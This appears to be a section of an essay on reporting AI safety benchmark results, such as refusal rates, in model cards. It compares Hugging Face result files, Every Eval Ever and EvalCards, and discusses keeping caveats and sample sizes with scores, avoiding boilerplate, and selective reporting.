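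The score has no unit. Hugging Face's documentation gives example scores of 20.90 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.412 on GPQA, so the first appears to be a percentage and the second a fraction. If one developer entered a refusal rate as 98 and another entered the same rate as 0.98, a leaderboard could make it look as if the second model refused almost nothing.

The format also has no field for the model snapshot. The file sits in the model's repository, but an old score can stay there after the developer uploads new weights.

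Some details belong to the benchmark rather than the result. According to Hugging Face, the benchmark maintainers' file can specify the split, the prompt and the scorer. The example for Humanity's Last Exam names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, so a developer who used a different judge would have to say so in the notes.

A result file can refer only to a dataset that its maintainers have registered as a benchmark, and Hugging Face has to add each benchmark to an approved list. This format therefore can't be used to report results on a developer's private prompts. If HarmSet is registered, its leaderboard would rank the 98% from 50 prompts beside scores from models tested on all 400. The maintainers could hide the model if they disputed the result, but that would also remove the score from public view on the model's page.

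The developer could avoid this by running the other 350 prompts. If the model refused 392 of the 400, the score would still be 98%, but the interval would narrow to 96.1–99.0%.

### Where the other facts can go

Two other formats have room for more detail. Every Eval Ever is a file format and public database for test results, and the Evaluation Cards site draws on it. EvalCards, the one-page summary that Dhar and colleagues proposed, is separate from Evaluation Cards.

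| Fact | Hugging Face result file | Every Eval Ever record | EvalCards page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tested | Notes | Own field | Footnote |
| Choice of items | Notes | List of item labels, with reasons in free text | Footnote |
| Metric | Task name | Own fields, including whether a lower score is better | Own column |
| AI judge | Benchmark's file, or notes | Own fields for the judge and its instructions | Footnote |
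| Runs | Notes | One record per run | Footnote |
| Interval | Notes | Own fields | Footnote |
| Settings | Notes | Own fields | Prompting method in a column, the rest in a footnote |
| Dataset revision | Own field | Free text | Footnote |
| Safeguards | Notes | Free text | Footnote |
| Who ran the test | Source and badges | Own field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer | Section for outside risk assessments |
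| Date | Own field | Own field | Footnote |
| Unsupported conclusion | Notes | Free text | Footnote |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the best of the three for a full record. It describes an optional companion file that stores every prompt, reply and score, which readers can use to run a paired comparison of two models or find faults that don't show up in an average. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks, they found that one model's official replies on a reasoning test were blank and had scored zero, although the same model gave real answers in the local run. A developer who publishes replies from a refusal test would first have to remove anything hazardous.

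The format accepts incomplete records, so the database can include old results whose settings nobody wrote down. But having a field doesn't mean that people will fill it in. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across the database's 31 source formats, 30% of records included the number of samples and 23% included the temperature.

An EvalCards page is easier for a person to read. Dhar and colleagues want such summaries to be easy to write, read and find, and they include a place for outside risk assessments. However, their preliminary layout has no column for the number of items or the interval, so both would end up in the developer's footnotes. Adding a column with entries such as "49 of 50" would fix much of this. The summary also can't supply detail that the developer never published. For OLMo 2, Dhar and colleagues found only an average safety score over six datasets, so they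 couldn't tell how the model did on any particular risk.

A developer can combine these formats by putting the three sentences in the model card and the full record in Every Eval Ever, and linking the two through a Hugging Face file. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that creates this file automatically, copying the dataset, task, score and date and adding the link. The tool supports only four benchmarks, none of which is a safety test, so the developer would have to write the file for a refusal test by hand.

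### Keeping the caveat with the number

When people copy scores from model cards into tables and announcements, they leave out caveats in the appendix, as they did with OpenAI's footnote about the SWE-bench tasks missing from GPT-5's evaluation.

Software can also separate a score from the details that accompany it. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a service that returns each score with its notes and source, but without the dataset revision or run date. The same page offers a ready-made file that combines scores from several benchmarks, and its example shows only model names, providers and scores.

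A caveat is safest inside the number or its label, because anyone who copies "49 of 50" also copies the sample size. A table row labeled "HarmSet, 50 of 400 prompts, self-run" keeps three facts with the score. The other facts can go directly below the table, with only the detailed settings on a linked page.

No published study seems to have tested whether a caveat beside a benchmark score changes what readers of a model card conclude. Dhar and colleagues call for experiments that compare short and detailed reports. Reuel and colleagues built a summary view with a fixed "Main caveat" field. The people they interviewed generally liked the site, but it has yet to be tested systematically with users. Some readers may also see a caveat only after they have chosen the model, since one person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read documentation only when they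 run into a problem.

The closest evidence comes from health journalism. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared press releases with the news stories based on them. When a release included a warning that the study couldn't show cause and effect, 46% of the stories included a similar warning, compared with 10% when the release had none. Careful press officers may work with careful journalists, so the comparison doesn't prove that the warnings in the releases caused the difference.

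Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. For about half of the releases, they suggested adding a statement of what the study could show about cause and effect, unless the release already had one. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news stories from this group and 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test because the press offices rejected 45 of the 111 suggestions and some releases in the comparison group already had a statement. Such statements appeared in 20% of stories based on releases that included one and 0% of stories based on releases that didn't, but that comparison is no longer randomised.

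Both studies suggest that news stories seldom include a caveat unless the press release does, and that even then most leave it out. If people who write about AI models behave similarly, developers need to put the most important caveat where it is hard to remove.

### What different developers owe

For a hobbyist who retrains an open model at home, one line would do in place of a system card, giving the number of test items, the testing tool and its version, the date, and who ran the test. A hobbyist who hasn't tested the model's safety should say so, and shouldn't copy the original model's refusal rate, because further training can weaken refusals. This would be more than most cards provide. Of the 32,000 Hugging Face cards in *What's documented in AI?*, 15.4% had a section on evaluation and 17.4% had one on limitations.

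A company that releases an open-weight model should report all twelve facts for every safety score, separate scores for each kind of harm, and results from a test without filters, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The company has the staff to do this work, and it can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for disputing a published claim, name the team that has to respond, and set a timetable.

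The developer of a frontier model should disclose all of this, along with the further evidence that a safety conclusion needs, such as a threshold and an account of how it elicited the model's capabilities. It should also give outsiders enough access to check the most important results, and share hazardous details with a trusted body. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on several kinds of context. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how they were chosen and paid.

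How much a card should disclose depends on what it claims about the model as well as on the developer's size. A hobbyist who advertises a model as safe for children should give readers evidence of that, while a large company can be brief when it reports a score on a trivia quiz.

### Cost, clutter and candour

Disclosing all this takes little extra work, though developers might object that it takes too much. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* blamed uninformative cards on how difficult they are to make. Reuel and colleagues accept that filling in new forms by hand duplicates effort, and that developers have seldom adopted such forms. But the developer of the invented card already knows how many prompts it used and who marked the replies, so writing the three sentences takes minutes. Standard harnesses log most of the settings, and Every Eval Ever has converters for three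 of those harnesses.

A developer can disclose how a test was run without paying for more prompts, repeated runs or expert marking. If the developer could afford only one run, the card can say so. If the card omits such details, anyone who wants to know what a score means may have to repeat the test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

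Clutter is a more serious problem, because three sentences beside each of 60 scores would make a card unreadable. A developer can state the shared settings once, note only the exceptions, and reserve the full three sentences for results that support a safety conclusion. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) supports keeping the top layer short, although it tested a different kind of document. In the study, 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public used either a short card or a long report on an AI system's risks and benefits. On average, people with the card finished their tasks faster and did them better, but some found it too simple for complex decisions and would need the full record behind the link.

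Candour may also put a developer at a disadvantage. A customer who sees "98%" on one card and "49 of 50 (89.5% to 99.6%)" on another may prefer the first model, even if both developers ran the same test. We have little evidence on how often this happens. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 53% of the press releases assigned a caveat received news coverage, compared with 56% of the others, so there was no sign of a large penalty. But journalists looking for a story may be more forgiving than customers choosing a product. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular Hugging Face cards. Models can therefore be popular despite such sections, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the sections put off any users.

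A developer may also lose less than it thinks by admitting that its first place is uncertain, because its lead may have been luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed the official SWE-bench leaderboard from February 2026 and placed 13 entries together in the leading tier.

Developers can reduce the penalty for disclosure by showing what their rivals' cards leave out. A comparison table can have a column for the number of items, with "not stated" wherever a rival's card omits it. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* goes further and treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that the developer chose not to make. If customers, leaderboard operators and regulators did the same, a 98% score reported without details would no longer look better than one reported with them.

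### Boilerplate

Required caveats can turn into phrases that nobody reads. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 mentioned limitations, but usually in general terms that weren't connected to particular choices in the test. A caveat is too general if it could appear unchanged in another model's card, as "Benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance" could. A more useful caveat describes the test itself, such as "All 50 prompts were in English."

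The EvalEval Coalition's pre-launch checklist covers details including the harness, settings, split, metric and a dated source, but not the number of items or an uncertainty interval. A developer could complete it and still publish "98%" from 50 prompts. It is better to ask for numbers, such as "49 of 50", than for general statements about limitations, which can easily become boilerplate.

### When it is fair to leave a result out

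Developers who worry that readers will give a weak result too much weight can reasonably leave it out if the test was faulty or didn't apply to the model. For example, if the harness lost half of the replies, the score would mislead people even with a caveat. The reason for leaving out a score has to be one that would apply whatever the score was, and developers should still name the test in the card and explain why there is no score.

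A small sample alone is not a good enough reason to leave out a result, because it can reveal a problem even when it can't show that a model is safe. If a model refused only 40 of 50 harmful requests, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate would run from 67% to 89%. That range would be too wide to give a precise failure rate, but it would suggest that the model fails to refuse at least 11% of such requests. A developer who left this result out because of its sample size would be hiding a serious finding.

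Leaving out a result is selective reporting if the score influenced the decision to leave it out. A developer who runs many small tests and publishes only the highest scores inflates the result, just as reporting the best of several runs would. Readers would be misled even if every published score were accurate and listed with the correct sample size.

It is unclear how often leading developers do this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that leading developers report and on ten that they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers had reported scores strategically or tuned their models to the benchmarks they report. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and it measured general capability, not refusals.

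A list of every safety test a developer ran, with a reason for each missing score, would let readers see which scores were left out. If the invented card's developer published the 49 of 50 and left out the 46 of 50 because it looks worse, the reporting would be selective, even with all twelve facts beside the published score.
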